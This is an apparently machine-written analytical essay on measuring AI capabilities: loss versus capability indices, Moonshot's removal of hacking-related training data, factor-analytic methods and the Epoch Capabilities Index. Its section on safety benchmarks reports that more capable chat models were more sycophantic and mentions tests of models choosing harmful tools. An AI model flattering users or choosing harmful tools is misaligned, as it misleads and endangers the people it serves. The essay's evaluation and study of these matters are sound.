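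OpenAI's chief scientist suggested that developers use loss to set common limits on progress. Responding for Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) objected that loss does not capture what models learn from reinforcement learning. He compared loss with Anthropic's capability index, an internal composite measure of overall ability. The figures below are from oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the comparison.

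| Model | Developer | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | Nearly the same for all three | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | Anthropic | Nearly the same for all three | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | Nearly the same for all three | 140 |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | OpenAI | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | OpenAI | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | OpenAI | 0.876 | 137 |

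o3 scores 22 points higher on the index than GPT-4o, although their losses are almost the same. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of this gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 predicts OpenAI's code better than o3 does but scores 12 points lower on the index. The difference in loss between GPT-4.5 and o3 equals more than a year of progress at the pace Cotra and colleagues found for 2022 to 2025, about 0.022 a year.

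Pretraining therefore does not fully determine a model's overall score. This rules out the simplest single-ability explanation, that the ability is just skill at predicting text, and the simplest computing-power explanation, that only pretraining counts. Kaplan chose these models to make this point, so they don't show how loose the relationship is in general. Lorica notes that over longer periods, falling loss has accompanied progress in reasoning, mathematics and cybersecurity.

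Zhang and colleagues' results are compatible with these results. They gave all their models the same final training and found that perplexity predicted the models' ranking. GPT-4o and o3 differ in this later stage of training, although o3's reinforcement learning went far beyond a few rounds of fine-tuning. Pretraining may set how much a model can gain from later training, and the later training may determine how much of that possible gain appears in its scores.

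The index is one number, so it cannot show which tests improved. In a deep world, reinforcement learning would have raised one ability and all the scores with it. In a contingent world, OpenAI would have trained o3 on many subjects separately, or raised a few scores enough to lift the index. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on Kaplan's article. Having that many environments would fit the contingent world, but a developer might also want variety because it improves a general ability. GPT-4o's and o3's scores on individual benchmarks would be more informative than the index, especially on subjects that OpenAI did not train for.

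### Kimi K3.1 Pro and hacking

Moonshot made a more specific change to its training in October 2026. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that the company's model was getting better at breaking into software as training continued after the initial stage. Moonshot traced the improvement to security-related text in the training data and to security tasks used in reinforcement learning. It removed both from the training of the version it planned to release but kept the general coding tasks.

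It then tested two models, the released one and a version trained without the cuts, on recently disclosed flaws in real software such as the Linux kernel. Each model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had to make the program run code of the attacker's choice. It passed a task if it succeeded within three attempts. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) also gives scores for two other models.

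| Model | Tasks solved | Equivalent out of 21 |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% | 7 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% | 17 |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% | 18 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the cuts | 90.5% | 19 |

All four percentages correspond to whole numbers of tasks out of 21, which would be an unlikely coincidence if the test were much larger, so it probably has 21 tasks or a small multiple of 21. If it has 21, the released model solved two fewer tasks than the version without the cuts, a difference that could easily be luck. The gains over Kimi K3 are much larger, at twelve tasks for the version without the cuts and ten for the released model. The released model kept 83% of the gain in percentage points, or 73% on the logit scale, which allows for the ceiling at 100%.

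Most of the improvement in hacking therefore came without the material aimed at hacking. This is evidence against a strictly contingent world, in which a developer would have had to train the ability separately. Thomson's model explains the result well, since finding a flaw in a program requires many of the same skills as fixing one, but a single general ability also explains it. However, Moonshot's filter may have missed some material, and the released model builds on K3, whose earlier training was not affected by the cuts.

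Constantin and Maier report only a hacking score for the version without the cuts, so we can't tell whether the cuts removed a specific ability or also lowered scores in mathematics and writing, which would mean the security material had been contributing to something more general. The released model's other scores did not fall below those of K3. For example, its score on Moonshot's test of long coding projects rose from 55.95% to 61.2%, and its share of false claims on a test of factual accuracy fell from 23.4% to 8.3%. But the released model also had much more reinforcement learning, and the resulting gains could easily hide a small loss from the cuts.

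### An experiment that would separate the explanations

Burnham suggests testing models on an unusual subject, with questions that could not have been in their training data, and checking whether the scores follow the shared factor. They would in a deep world but not in a contingent one, because no developer would have worked on the subject. However, outsiders don't know what models saw in training, so they can't tell which subjects are unusual. Burnham also suspects that tests on which the best models do badly attract more attention, which would make the available unusual tests a biased sample.

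A researcher who controls the training can avoid both problems. The researcher would take many copies of one base model and choose six subjects, such as coding, mathematics, law and chemistry. For each copy, a separate coin toss for each subject would decide whether the copy received a fixed amount of extra training in that subject. One more toss would decide whether the copy received a large amount of further general pretraining. The researcher would then test every copy on new questions in all six subjects and in several others that no copy had trained on.

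Assigning extra training by coin toss breaks the link between developers' priorities and the rest of a model's training, because every copy has the same chance of receiving extra training in everything. Comparing the average scores of copies with and without extra coding training would show how that training affected each score. The explanations predict different results for this comparison.

| Explanation | Effect of extra coding training on other subjects | Effect of further general pretraining |
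|---|---|---|
| One underlying ability | All rise, in the same proportions whichever subject the training covered | All rise in those same proportions |
| Computing power lifting separate abilities | None | Each rises according to how much the data covers it |
| Developers' work on every benchmark | None | Little |
| Overlapping skills | Subjects that share skills with coding rise, and others do not | All rise, according to the skills the data improves |
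| Mutualism | Little at first | All rise, and more in copies that had the coding training first |

The proportions in the first row best distinguish one underlying ability from overlapping skills. Suppose extra coding training raised mathematics scores by twice as much as law scores. If there is one underlying ability, extra chemistry training should also raise mathematics by twice as much as law. With overlapping skills, the ratio would depend on the subject being trained. The order of training matters for mutualism, since an early gain in coding can help other abilities only if those abilities continue to grow.

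Some copies would need to repeat the same training with a different random starting order, to show how much scores vary by chance. The new questions should also look different from the training examples, because practice with one format can raise a score without improving the ability being tested. Zhang and colleagues did 1,464 fine-tuning runs, so academic researchers could probably afford the experiment's fine-tuning with small models, although the general pretraining would cost more. Only a large developer could run the experiment on models like o3 or Kimi K3.1 Pro. Reinforcement learning accounts for much more of the training in these models, and small models may be a poor guide to them.

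## How to separate specific abilities from the shared factor

People who choose or study models often want to know what a model is unusually good at. Suppose a model scores 2.0, 1.8 and 1.9 standard deviations above average on the invented suite's three mathematics benchmarks, and 1.0, 1.1 and 0.9 on its three coding benchmarks. The model is well above average at both, but more so at mathematics.

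The simplest correction subtracts the model's own mean, 1.45, from all six scores. This leaves 0.55, 0.35 and 0.45 for mathematics and −0.45, −0.35 and −0.55 for coding. The gap between the mathematics and coding averages is 0.9. Across models, this gap has a standard deviation of 0.6, so the model's mathematics advantage is 1.5 standard deviations. About one model in fifteen would have a larger advantage.

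The gap between the two group averages is less reliable than either average. If the specific part of each score is pure measurement error, each average has a variance of 0.86, of which 0.79 is real, so its reliability is 0.92. Subtracting one average from the other removes the shared factor, which accounts for most of the real variance, but leaves the errors of both averages. The gap has a variance of 0.36, of which 0.22 is real, so its reliability is 0.61. The best estimate of the model's true advantage is therefore 0.61 × 0.9, or 0.55, with a 95% interval from about 0 to 1.1. With ten benchmarks per group instead of three, the gap's reliability would be 0.84.

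### Burnaby's projection

Subtracting the mean is a special case of the size correction that Burnaby proposed in 1966. In matrix notation, the corrected scores are

X(I − bb′),

where X is the score matrix, b is a column of weights that gives the direction of the size axis, b′ is the same weights written as a row, and I is the identity matrix, which leaves scores unchanged. The squares of the weights must add up to 1. Multiplying X by b gives each model's position along the axis, multiplying by b′ turns that position back into six scores, and the formula subtracts those scores from the originals.

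In the invented suite, the first principal component has six equal weights of 1/√6, or 0.408. The example model's scores add up to 8.7, so its position on this component is 8.7 × 0.408 = 3.55. Multiplying by 0.408 again gives 1.45 for each benchmark, which is the model's mean score.

The projection differs from subtracting the mean when the weights are unequal. For the vole skulls, the weights were 2/3 for log length, 2/3 for log width and 1/3 for log height. A large skull exactly on the size axis might be 0.2 above average in log length and log width and 0.1 above average in log height. Burnaby's method reduces all three differences to zero. Subtracting their mean of 0.17 would leave 0.03, 0.03 and −0.07, so the skull would look unusually flat even though it has the normal shape for its size.

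Burnaby wanted to compare populations even when the samples mixed growth stages or local conditions had affected size. Reyment and Banfield (1976) applied Burnaby's method to fossil foraminifera, single-celled sea creatures with shells, using six measurements of 278 shells in six groups. According to the covariances they published, the size axis accounts for about 82% of the variation within groups. It also accounts for 99% of the squared distance between the averages of the first and third groups, but only 3% of that between the first and second. Burnaby's method would therefore remove nearly all of the difference between the first and third groups and leave the difference between the first and second almost unchanged.

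Biologists usually have to estimate the axis from the same measurements they want to correct. Gower (1976) restates Burnaby's results in more general matrix algebra and discusses two ways to do this. Biologists usually use the first principal component of the average covariance matrix within groups, which assumes that every group has the same matrix. Klingenberg warns against using the first component of all the groups combined and prefers common principal components, which assume only that the groups' axes point in the same directions and let the amount of variation along each axis differ between groups.

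### When groups have different size axes

The method fails if the groups do not share an axis. Suppose developer A's models gain one standard deviation in mathematics and one in coding with each step up in general ability, while developer B's gain one in mathematics and two in coding. Projecting out A's axis removes all the differences among A's models, but among B's models each step up leaves a residual of −0.5 in mathematics and +0.5 in coding. B's best models would look like coding specialists and its weakest like mathematics specialists, even though all of B's models lie on a single line.

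An axis halfway between the two would create false specialists at both developers. Burnaby suggested removing the axes of all the groups, but with two scores and two axes this leaves nothing. The waterstriders had four measurements and three populations, so removing three different axes would leave only one dimension. Even small angles between axes matter: the largest between two waterstrider populations was 21 degrees, and projecting out one population's axis would leave 36% (the sine of 21 degrees) of the other's spread along its own axis.

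An analyst of benchmark scores can check for this by estimating the axis separately for each developer or generation of models. If the corrected scores within a group still rise or fall steadily with overall ability, that is a warning sign.

### Trade-offs created by the arithmetic

A second problem is that the projection can create an apparent trade-off between benchmarks even when every model shares the same axis. In the invented suite, it changes the correlation between a mathematics and a coding benchmark from 0.68 to −0.39.

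The first component accounts for 4.62/6, or 0.77, of every variance and covariance in the matrix. Removing it therefore subtracts 0.77 from every entry.

| Entry in the matrix | Before | After | Correlation after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance of one benchmark | 1.00 | 0.23 | – |
| Two benchmarks in the same group | 0.79 | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| Mathematics and coding | 0.68 | −0.09 | −0.39 |

The true shared factor accounts for only 0.68 of each covariance. If an analyst could observe that factor and subtract its exact contribution, what remained of the mathematics and coding scores would be uncorrelated. Subtracting the component removes too much because it also contains some of the mathematics and coding factors.

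The effect is even stronger for group averages. When the six scores must add up to zero, a model's mathematics average is always the negative of its coding average, such as 0.45 and −0.45 for the example model. The two averages therefore correlate at −1 across models, regardless of the models' abilities.

In Krakauer's data, removing the first component gives a correlation of −0.80 between GSM8K, which tests school arithmetic, and GPQA Diamond, which tests graduate-level science. Removing the trend with release date gives +0.47 for the same models and tests. Krakauer argues that the negative correlations are real because many appear in two successive periods. However, removing the first component pushes correlations down in every period, so their persistence is weak evidence of a trade-off, though it may help show which tests belong together.

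The same arithmetic makes a second component easy to misread. Burnham first described Epoch AI's second component as "good at agentic tasks, but bad at vision… and also bad at math?" Like Wright's contrast between skull and limbs, the component shows only relative strengths. The example model's corrected coding scores are negative, yet it codes better than about five-sixths of all models.

To test for a real trade-off, an analyst can estimate general ability from a third group of tests, such as science questions, and correct the mathematics and coding scores for it. If the science tests had the same correlations as the others in the invented suite, correcting for the average of three of them would leave mathematics and coding correlated at +0.31. This correlation remains because three tests measure the shared factor imperfectly. The bias is now towards a positive correlation, so a clearly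 negative one would be much better evidence that gains in one ability reduce the other.

### Regression on an outside measure

Researchers can also estimate general ability from something other than test scores. Klingenberg considers regression suitable when biologists know the size variable in advance and measure it separately, as they can with body weight. The corrected value is the difference between the actual measurement and the one expected for an animal of that weight. For AI models, training compute, the number of parameters or the release date could take the place of body weight.

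Suppose training compute correlates at 0.7 with every benchmark in the suite, and the example model's compute is 1.4 standard deviations above average. Its expected score on each benchmark is 0.7 × 1.4, or 0.98 standard deviations above average. The model scores 0.92 above expectation in mathematics and 0.02 above in coding. Its coding is therefore normal for its compute, although Burnaby's method classed coding as a weakness.

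This correction usually removes too little of the shared factor. In the example, mathematics and coding would still correlate at (0.68 − 0.49) / (1 − 0.49), or 0.37, because compute does not capture everything the benchmarks share. The method also assumes that the analyst has accurate compute figures and has correctly modeled how scores vary with compute.

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* shows how much correlation between subtasks can remain after adjusting for model size. Kearns used the scores of 4,395 models on 19 reasoning subtasks of BBH and fitted an S-shaped curve of score against number of parameters for each subtask. The curves explained between 12% and 52% of the variance. Subtracting the scores they predicted lowered the average rank correlation between subtasks only from 0.64 to 0.48. Parallel analysis then suggested six factors instead of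 five, although the sixth barely passed the threshold.

### The structured capabilities model

Kearns also built model size into a factor analysis, which he calls the structured capabilities model. In this model, size affects several underlying capabilities, which in turn affect the scores. Each subtask also has its own error term, so the capabilities, unlike principal components, don't have to account for variation specific to a single subtask.

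The model first converts each score with log((s − c) / (1 − s)), where s is the share of correct answers and c is the share expected from guessing. On four-choice questions, c is 0.25, so a score of 0.625, halfway between guessing and a perfect score, becomes 0. Kearns compared five-factor versions of the model with and without this conversion, and with and without model size.

| Scores | Model size included | Largest factors' shares of common variance |
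|---|---|---|
| Raw | No | 72%, 16% |
| Converted | No | 41%, 37%, 14% |
| Converted | Yes | 41%, 36%, 14% |

Kearns concludes that the dominant factor in ordinary factor analyses is a stand-in for model size, and that including size shows it to be illusory. But in the middle row of the table, the dominant factor disappears when the scores are converted, before size is added, which suggests that the conversion removed it. The three large factors in the full model also still depend strongly on size, which explains 38% to 55% of the variance in each.

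The three factors may partly reflect how difficult the tasks are. The first covers tasks such as counting objects and rises in fairly small models, while the third covers tasks that require tracking several changes and appears mainly in the largest models. Tests whose scores improve at different model sizes can form separate groups even if they draw on the same ability.

To test the model's predictions, Kearns held out one subtask at a time, fitted its relationship to the capabilities on the lowest 80% of scores, and predicted the highest 20%. The average squared error was 1.16, compared with 1.47 for principal components, but the difference was not statistically significant, and about 70% of it came from one subtask, Temporal Sequences.

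### Bifactor models

A bifactor model, like Wright's model of the chickens, has one general factor for all the tests and a group factor for each set of related tests. It estimates all the factors together, which avoids subtracting an average that already contains some of the group factors. It assumes that all the factors are uncorrelated.

Given the invented suite's loadings, the example model's most likely position is 1.55 standard deviations above average on the shared factor, 1.14 above on the mathematics factor and 0.52 below on the coding factor. Because the group factors have small loadings, they add only 0.38 to the mathematics scores and subtract only 0.17 from the coding scores.

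However, the correlations in the suite do not uniquely determine those loadings. Treating the shared factor as mathematical ability fits them equally well. The mathematics benchmarks would then have loadings of 0.89 on the shared factor and no group factor, while the coding benchmarks would have loadings of 0.77 on the shared factor and 0.45 on a coding factor. The example model would be a stronger generalist, with a shared-factor score of 1.87, a weakness in coding and no special strength in mathematics.

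| Method | Mathematics | Coding | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original group averages | 1.90 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Burnaby's projection | 0.45 | −0.45 | 0.90 |
| Regression on compute | 0.92 | 0.02 | 0.90 |
| Bifactor, contribution of group factors | 0.38 | −0.17 | 0.55 |
| Bifactor with mathematics as the shared factor | 0 | −0.32 | 0.32 |

The last gap is smaller because the shared factor, which now affects mathematics more than coding, accounts for part of the mathematics advantage. Adding the shared factor back gives the same estimates in both bifactor versions, 1.66 for mathematics and 1.11 for coding. The data therefore support the claim that the model is better at mathematics than at coding. Whether this is a strength in mathematics or a weakness in coding depends on how the analyst defines general ability.

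A third group of benchmarks would help, because the correlations between three groups are enough to determine the loadings on the shared factor. Wright had three groups, the skull, wing and leg. This works only if the groups have nothing in common besides the shared factor. If two of them also share an ability that the third lacks, the shared factor will be weighted towards those two.

Even a bifactor model can seem to show a trade-off. The original version assumes that the mathematics and coding factors are uncorrelated, but models' estimated scores on them correlate at −0.79. With only two group averages to work from, evidence that a model is strong on one group factor is also evidence that its shared factor is lower than its benchmark scores suggest or that its other group factor is weak. Analysts should therefore test relationships between factors inside the statistical model, not by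 correlating the estimated scores.

Hardy and colleagues compared six structures using answers to individual questions by more than 4,000 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard. They repeatedly sampled questions from the six benchmarks, fitted each structure and tested its predictions on held-out answers. The first number below is the error in reproducing the correlations (lower is better). The second is the chance that the fitted structure assigns a random correct answer a higher probability of being correct than a random wrong one.

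| Structure | Error in correlations | Accuracy on held-out answers |
|---|---|---|
| Separate, uncorrelated factor for each benchmark | 0.09 | 0.95 |
| One general factor | 0.06 | 0.90 |
| General factor acting through benchmark factors | 0.05 | 0.94 |
| Correlated benchmark factors | 0.05 | 0.73 |
| Bifactor | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| Bifactor with correlated benchmark factors | 0.04 | 0.77 |

The bifactor model does well both at reproducing the correlations between benchmarks and at predicting new answers. The most flexible structure reproduces the correlations best but predicts new answers much worse, a sign of overfitting. A model with uncorrelated benchmark factors predicts answers just as accurately as the bifactor model, so the evidence for a general factor comes from the correlations.

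Benchmark names only partly identified the group factors. When Hardy and colleagues assigned questions to benchmarks at random, the flexible structures still fitted well. All six structures also underestimated how strongly questions from different benchmarks were related.

The general factor rose by 1.05 units for each tenfold increase in parameters, and this estimate was very stable. The factor specific to MMLU-Pro rose by 0.52 units, while the other five specific factors changed by −0.08 to 0.13. Regressing MMLU-Pro scores on model size would therefore remove, along with general ability, some of the specific knowledge the exam measures.

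Hardy and colleagues also suggest that training models to follow instructions may involve a trade-off. Models with a chat template were lower on the MuSR factor but 1.82 units higher on the factor for IFEval, which tests instruction following. Their general factor was also 0.22 lower, so under the factor model their MuSR results should be lower in absolute terms, not just relative to their other abilities. This is better evidence of a trade-off than a negative correlation produced by subtraction, though it still comes from comparing existing models.

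An analyst can also check whether group factors improve predictions. *CogBattery* (2026) tests this on cognitive tasks for language models. Adding scores from tasks in the same group to a prediction from the first component reduced the typical error by 3%, with an interval from a 6% increase to a 6% reduction. This result does not rule out modest group factors. In the invented suite, where the groups are real by design, weighting the other five benchmarks by group instead of equally would reduce the error by only about 7%.

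### Multidimensional item response theory

Hardy and colleagues used a version of the bifactor model designed for single questions. It belongs to multidimensional item response theory, which predicts passes and failures from several abilities instead of one. For a question that depends on general ability g and one specific ability s, the chance of a correct answer is

1 / (1 + exp(−(a₁g + a₂s − d))),

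where a₁ and a₂ show how strongly the question depends on each ability and d is its difficulty. With a₁ = 1.2, a₂ = 0.8 and d = 1, a model with g = 1.5 and s = 0.5 has a 77% chance of passing. If s were −0.5, the chance would be 60%.

The formula assumes that once the abilities are accounted for, a model's answers to different questions are independent. Hardy and colleagues found many pairs of questions for which this assumption was false. Like ordinary factor models, the formula also adds the abilities together, which would be wrong for a question that requires both.

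In 2026, researchers applied this approach to whole-benchmark scores to extend the Epoch Capabilities Index from one ability to four, which they called fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities, and legacy question answering. They also included groups of people as test-takers, from average adults to committees of experts. Including people shows the limits of a single scale, because most people find the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI easy and do little better than chance on GPQA, while many models show the opposite pattern.

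Only 6% of the score table was filled, with about six scores per test-taker. The scores alone did not determine the four abilities, and repeated runs gave different axes until the researchers added two assumptions. Experts had to be at least as good as less skilled people at everything, and later models in a product line were expected to improve on earlier ones. Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently. The four-ability model predicted left-out scores better than a single scale did, but its axes depend on these assumptions as well as on the scores.

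The four abilities are not corrected for a shared factor. All the loadings are positive, and one model can score high on all four axes, so a high agentic score does not by itself show a specific strength in agentic work. The legacy axis is not very informative for the newest models, because nobody had tested them on the benchmarks that mainly define it.

### Safety benchmarks and general capability

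Separating specific abilities from general ones matters for safety tests because a developer could present an ordinary gain in capability as progress on safety. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) checked for this problem by computing the first component of twelve capability benchmarks and its rank correlation with each safety benchmark. The component accounted for 71% of the variance among 26 chat models. They also used estimates of training compute, available for 21 of the models, as an outside measure.

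| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability | Correlation with compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers people prefer | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding stereotypes | 0.29 | 0.03 |
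| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful behaviour in text games | −0.50 | −0.32 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 | −0.67 |

Higher scores mean safer behaviour on every test. The capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 0.68 on average, so ETHICS and TruthfulQA tracked general capability at least as closely as an ordinary capability test would. Ren and colleagues kept the safety tests out of the component and subtracted nothing from their scores, so the arithmetic did not create the negative correlations, and the more capable chat models in their sample were in fact more sycophantic.

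The tests that correlate positively with capability mostly measure knowledge, while the two that correlate negatively measure how a model tends to behave. Ren and colleagues caution against relying on that distinction without checking it. For example, calibration is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. One measure of it, the Brier score, correlated at 0.96 with accuracy on MMLU, while a direct measure of calibration error correlated at only 0.20. The Brier score also rewards accuracy, because it combines calibration with how well a model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

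A benchmark that correlates highly with capability can still measure something else. Even at a correlation of 0.82, about a third of the variance in the ranking is separate from capability, and some of that could be a real difference in safety. A low correlation does not show that a test is good, since random scores would also have one.

Later studies of model behavior have found weaker relationships. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests whether models choose harmful tools when they could avoid them, reports a correlation of about 0.10 between safety and users' ratings of general quality. Gemini 2.5 Pro had one of the highest ratings but one of the worst safety results.

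*Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) shows how much such results depend on the sample. The correlation between capability and scores on misalignment tests was −0.45 among 21 older models but 0.07 among 19 newer ones. On one set of harmful requests, half of the 22 models tested refused everything, so their scores could not be used to tell them apart. After the researchers adjusted the safety rankings for capability, the company that built a model accounted for roughly a third of the remaining variation on one kind of safety test and more than half on another. This is likely because companies train their models differently, though the comparison covers only a few companies.

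## Which scores to report

Claude Opus 4.5 scores 152 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and a model that OpenAI released in October 2025 scores 151. Epoch AI's web page *Claude Opus 4.5* lists both scores, along with results on single benchmarks that differ much more. The Claude model solves 14% of a set of chess puzzles, and the OpenAI model solves 48%. On FrontierMath Tier 4, which tests research-level mathematics, the Claude model scores 5% and the OpenAI model 20%. A buyer who saw only the index would think the two models were nearly equal.

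An evaluator can publish one composite index, an index with a few subscores, or a full profile with a score for every ability. The table applies each choice to the example model from the invented suite of mathematics and coding benchmarks.

| Type of report | Published scores | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Composite index | 1.45 | A model with 1.45 on every benchmark looks identical |
| Index with subscores | 1.45 overall, 1.90 in mathematics, 1.00 in coding | Differences within each subject disappear |
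| Full profile | 2.0, 1.8, 1.9, 1.0, 1.1, 0.9 | Each score depends on little data |

Scores within each subject differ by at most 0.2, while the specific part of each score has a standard deviation of 0.46. If that part is measurement error, the full profile adds nothing useful to the two subscores.

Estimating a profile of abilities takes a lot of data. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) extended Epoch AI's index to four abilities. In six of its ten runs, the best AI models had probably passed the average human in fluid intelligence, and in the other four they had not. Both answers fitted the scores equally well. When the researchers tried three abilities instead, the runs split between two solutions.

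### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) puts models on one scale even if they took different benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula

expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(C − D))),

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. The curve is S-shaped. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, and the curve flattens out near 0% and 100%.

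The slope shows how quickly scores rise with capability. *A benchmark is a sensor* explains that a benchmark with questions of similar difficulty is very sensitive, but only over a narrow range. One with questions of varied difficulty covers a wider range less precisely. Epoch AI illustrates this with two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4.

| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
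|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

Suppose a model scores 39% on WeirdML and 72% on ARC-AGI. The first score alone would suggest a capability of 140, and the second 150. If the benchmarks are equally noisy, the best estimate is about 148, because a small change in capability changes the expected ARC-AGI score much more than the expected WeirdML score. The ECI therefore gives more weight to benchmarks that separate models near the model's level, whereas a plain average weights every benchmark equally.

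Epoch AI estimates the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from the benchmark scores, but the scores alone cannot fix the scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) explains that adding the same number to every capability and difficulty leaves the expected scores unchanged. So does doubling every capability and difficulty and halving the slopes. Epoch AI therefore sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. These two anchor models have no uncertainty by definition, and every other model has a 90% interval for its position relative to them.

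The index started with nearly 40 benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* now lists 59, with index values for 264 models. Epoch AI runs 13 of these, takes 32 from other leaderboards and uses developers' reported scores for the other 14. The benchmarks range from older tests such as GSM8K to MirrorCode, in which models rebuild whole programs. Epoch AI rescales the scores so that random guessing counts as 0 and the highest possible score, given known errors in the questions, counts as 1. A model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% to receive an index value.

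An ECI score is meaningful only in comparison with other ECI scores. Epoch AI describes the scale as linear, so a 10-point gain should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on it, but a model that scores 150 is not 15% more capable than one that scores 130. When the index was launched, a 5-point gain roughly matched a doubling of METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete. According to Epoch AI, the highest ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training.

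Ho and colleagues acknowledge that one number cannot fully describe a model's capabilities. Claude models do better on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified than their overall capability predicts, and worse on GeoBench, which involves images. Gemini models tend to do the reverse.

### Whether the index has a natural unit

A rise from 6 to 14 points a year is a real acceleration only if the points are all the same size. Gregory Lewis argues in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* (August 2026) that nobody can establish this. One degree Celsius is the same difference in temperature anywhere on the scale, but the size of an ECI point comes from the S-shaped logistic curve. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, that curve makes going from 27% to 50% count as one unit and from 50% to 88% count as two.

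Other curves fit the scores about as well as the logistic curve. Ho and colleagues found an R² of 0.864 for the logistic curve and 0.868 for a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%. Lewis considers this a fairly minor problem, because the index correlates at about 0.97 with the models' plain ranking and most reasonable curves would give a similar overall trend.

Lewis is more concerned about the assumption that the curves for all benchmarks have the same shape and differ only in difficulty and slope. There is no obvious reason why this should be true of chess puzzles and science exams. Without this assumption, the scores determine the order of the models but not the distances between them.

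New benchmarks make the distances harder to interpret, because designers write tests that separate the models of their time. In Lewis's analysis of the ECI data, benchmarks released from 2024 onwards have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as those of earlier ones. The acceleration in 2024 coincided with the first reasoning models and with many new tests of mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which suit those models. Part of the acceleration may therefore come from the change in tests. Lewis calls this evidence "far from conclusive", since a real acceleration could produce the same pattern.

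The choice of scale can change the conclusion. Claude Opus 4.5 has a time horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 one of 719. In minutes, the step between them is larger than all the progress in AI up to Opus 4.5, but it is only 1.3 doublings, or about 6.5 ECI points at the rate Epoch AI gave. *Over eight months of progress in two* reports that Anthropic fitted a straight line to its own version of the index and found Claude Opus 4.7 about 1 point above it, within the margin of error. On a stretched scale, the trend might not be straight, and the same model could appear ahead of it or behind it.

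Epoch AI qualifies its claim of linearity by warning that other things people care about may not be linear in ECI points. One defence of the index is that it makes useful predictions. Ho and colleagues found that it explained 85% of the variance in the logarithm of time horizon, compared with a median of 62% for single benchmarks. A commenter on Lewis's essay argued that engineers manage with imperfect scales by checking whether they predict the outcomes that matter. These arguments support using the index to make predictions, but they don't show that its points are equal in size, because the researchers chose to predict the logarithm. Another commenter wrote that almost everyone who works on these metrics already agrees with Lewis.

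Biologists face a milder form of the problem when they choose between millimetres and logarithms. Huxley could justify logarithms because growing tissue multiplies, but evaluators have no comparable theory of capability. Evaluators can still use the index to rank models. For claims about how much a model has improved, Lewis recommends more specific evidence, such as security incidents or economic effects. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* suggests tracking milestones directly and comparing sample outputs side by side.

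### How duplicates and weights change the leader

A composite index also depends on which benchmarks it includes and how much each one counts. BBH and MMLU-Pro, which rank models almost identically, together make up a third of the Open LLM Leaderboard's six-benchmark average.

Sha and Zhao removed MMLU-Pro and recalculated the ranking. The leader fell to fourth place, and a version of Qwen2.5-72B took first. Nine of the top ten models stayed in the top ten, and about 97% of model pairs kept the same order. However, 1,477 of the 4,576 models moved by more than 100 places.

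Sha and Zhao then kept all six benchmarks and drew 10,000 sets of random weights for them. The leader changed in 38% of trials, and 23 models came first at least once. These weights were often very unequal, with the largest averaging about 41% of the total. When the weights stayed close to equal, typically within 5 percentage points of one-sixth, the leader still changed in 12% of trials.

The order changes because the benchmarks rank the models somewhat differently, and a duplicate gives one of those rankings extra weight. The leader under equal weights, for example, was only 441st on MATH, so it would be a poor choice for someone who needed a model for mathematics. Sha and Zhao present this instability as a consequence of redundancy, but redundancy alone would make the order more stable. If all six benchmarks ranked the models identically, no choice of positive weights could change the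 leader.

A search for the four benchmarks that best reproduced the full ranking selected IFEval, BBH, MATH and MMLU-Pro. This set keeps both near-duplicates because the original average also double-counts what they measure. A shorter suite can therefore reproduce an index very accurately and still have the same fault.

The ECI can double-count too. Its formula treats benchmark results as independent once a model's capability is known, so two near-identical benchmarks would count as two separate pieces of evidence. Epoch AI prevents this for the two versions of FrontierMath by using only the newer score when a model has both.

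### The limit on a two-benchmark composite

Sha and Zhao also prove a limit on how well one composite can represent two benchmarks. If the standardised scores correlate at r, no positive weights can make the composite correlate with both of them at more than

√((1 + r) / 2).

Weighting the two standardized scores equally reaches this limit. Their sum has a variance of 2 + 2r and a covariance of 1 + r with each score, so its correlation with each is (1 + r) / √(2 + 2r), which simplifies to √((1 + r) / 2). Giving one score more weight raises its correlation with the composite but lowers the other's.

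| Correlation between the benchmarks | Highest correlation with both |
|---|---|
| 0.96 (BBH and MMLU-Pro) | 0.99 |
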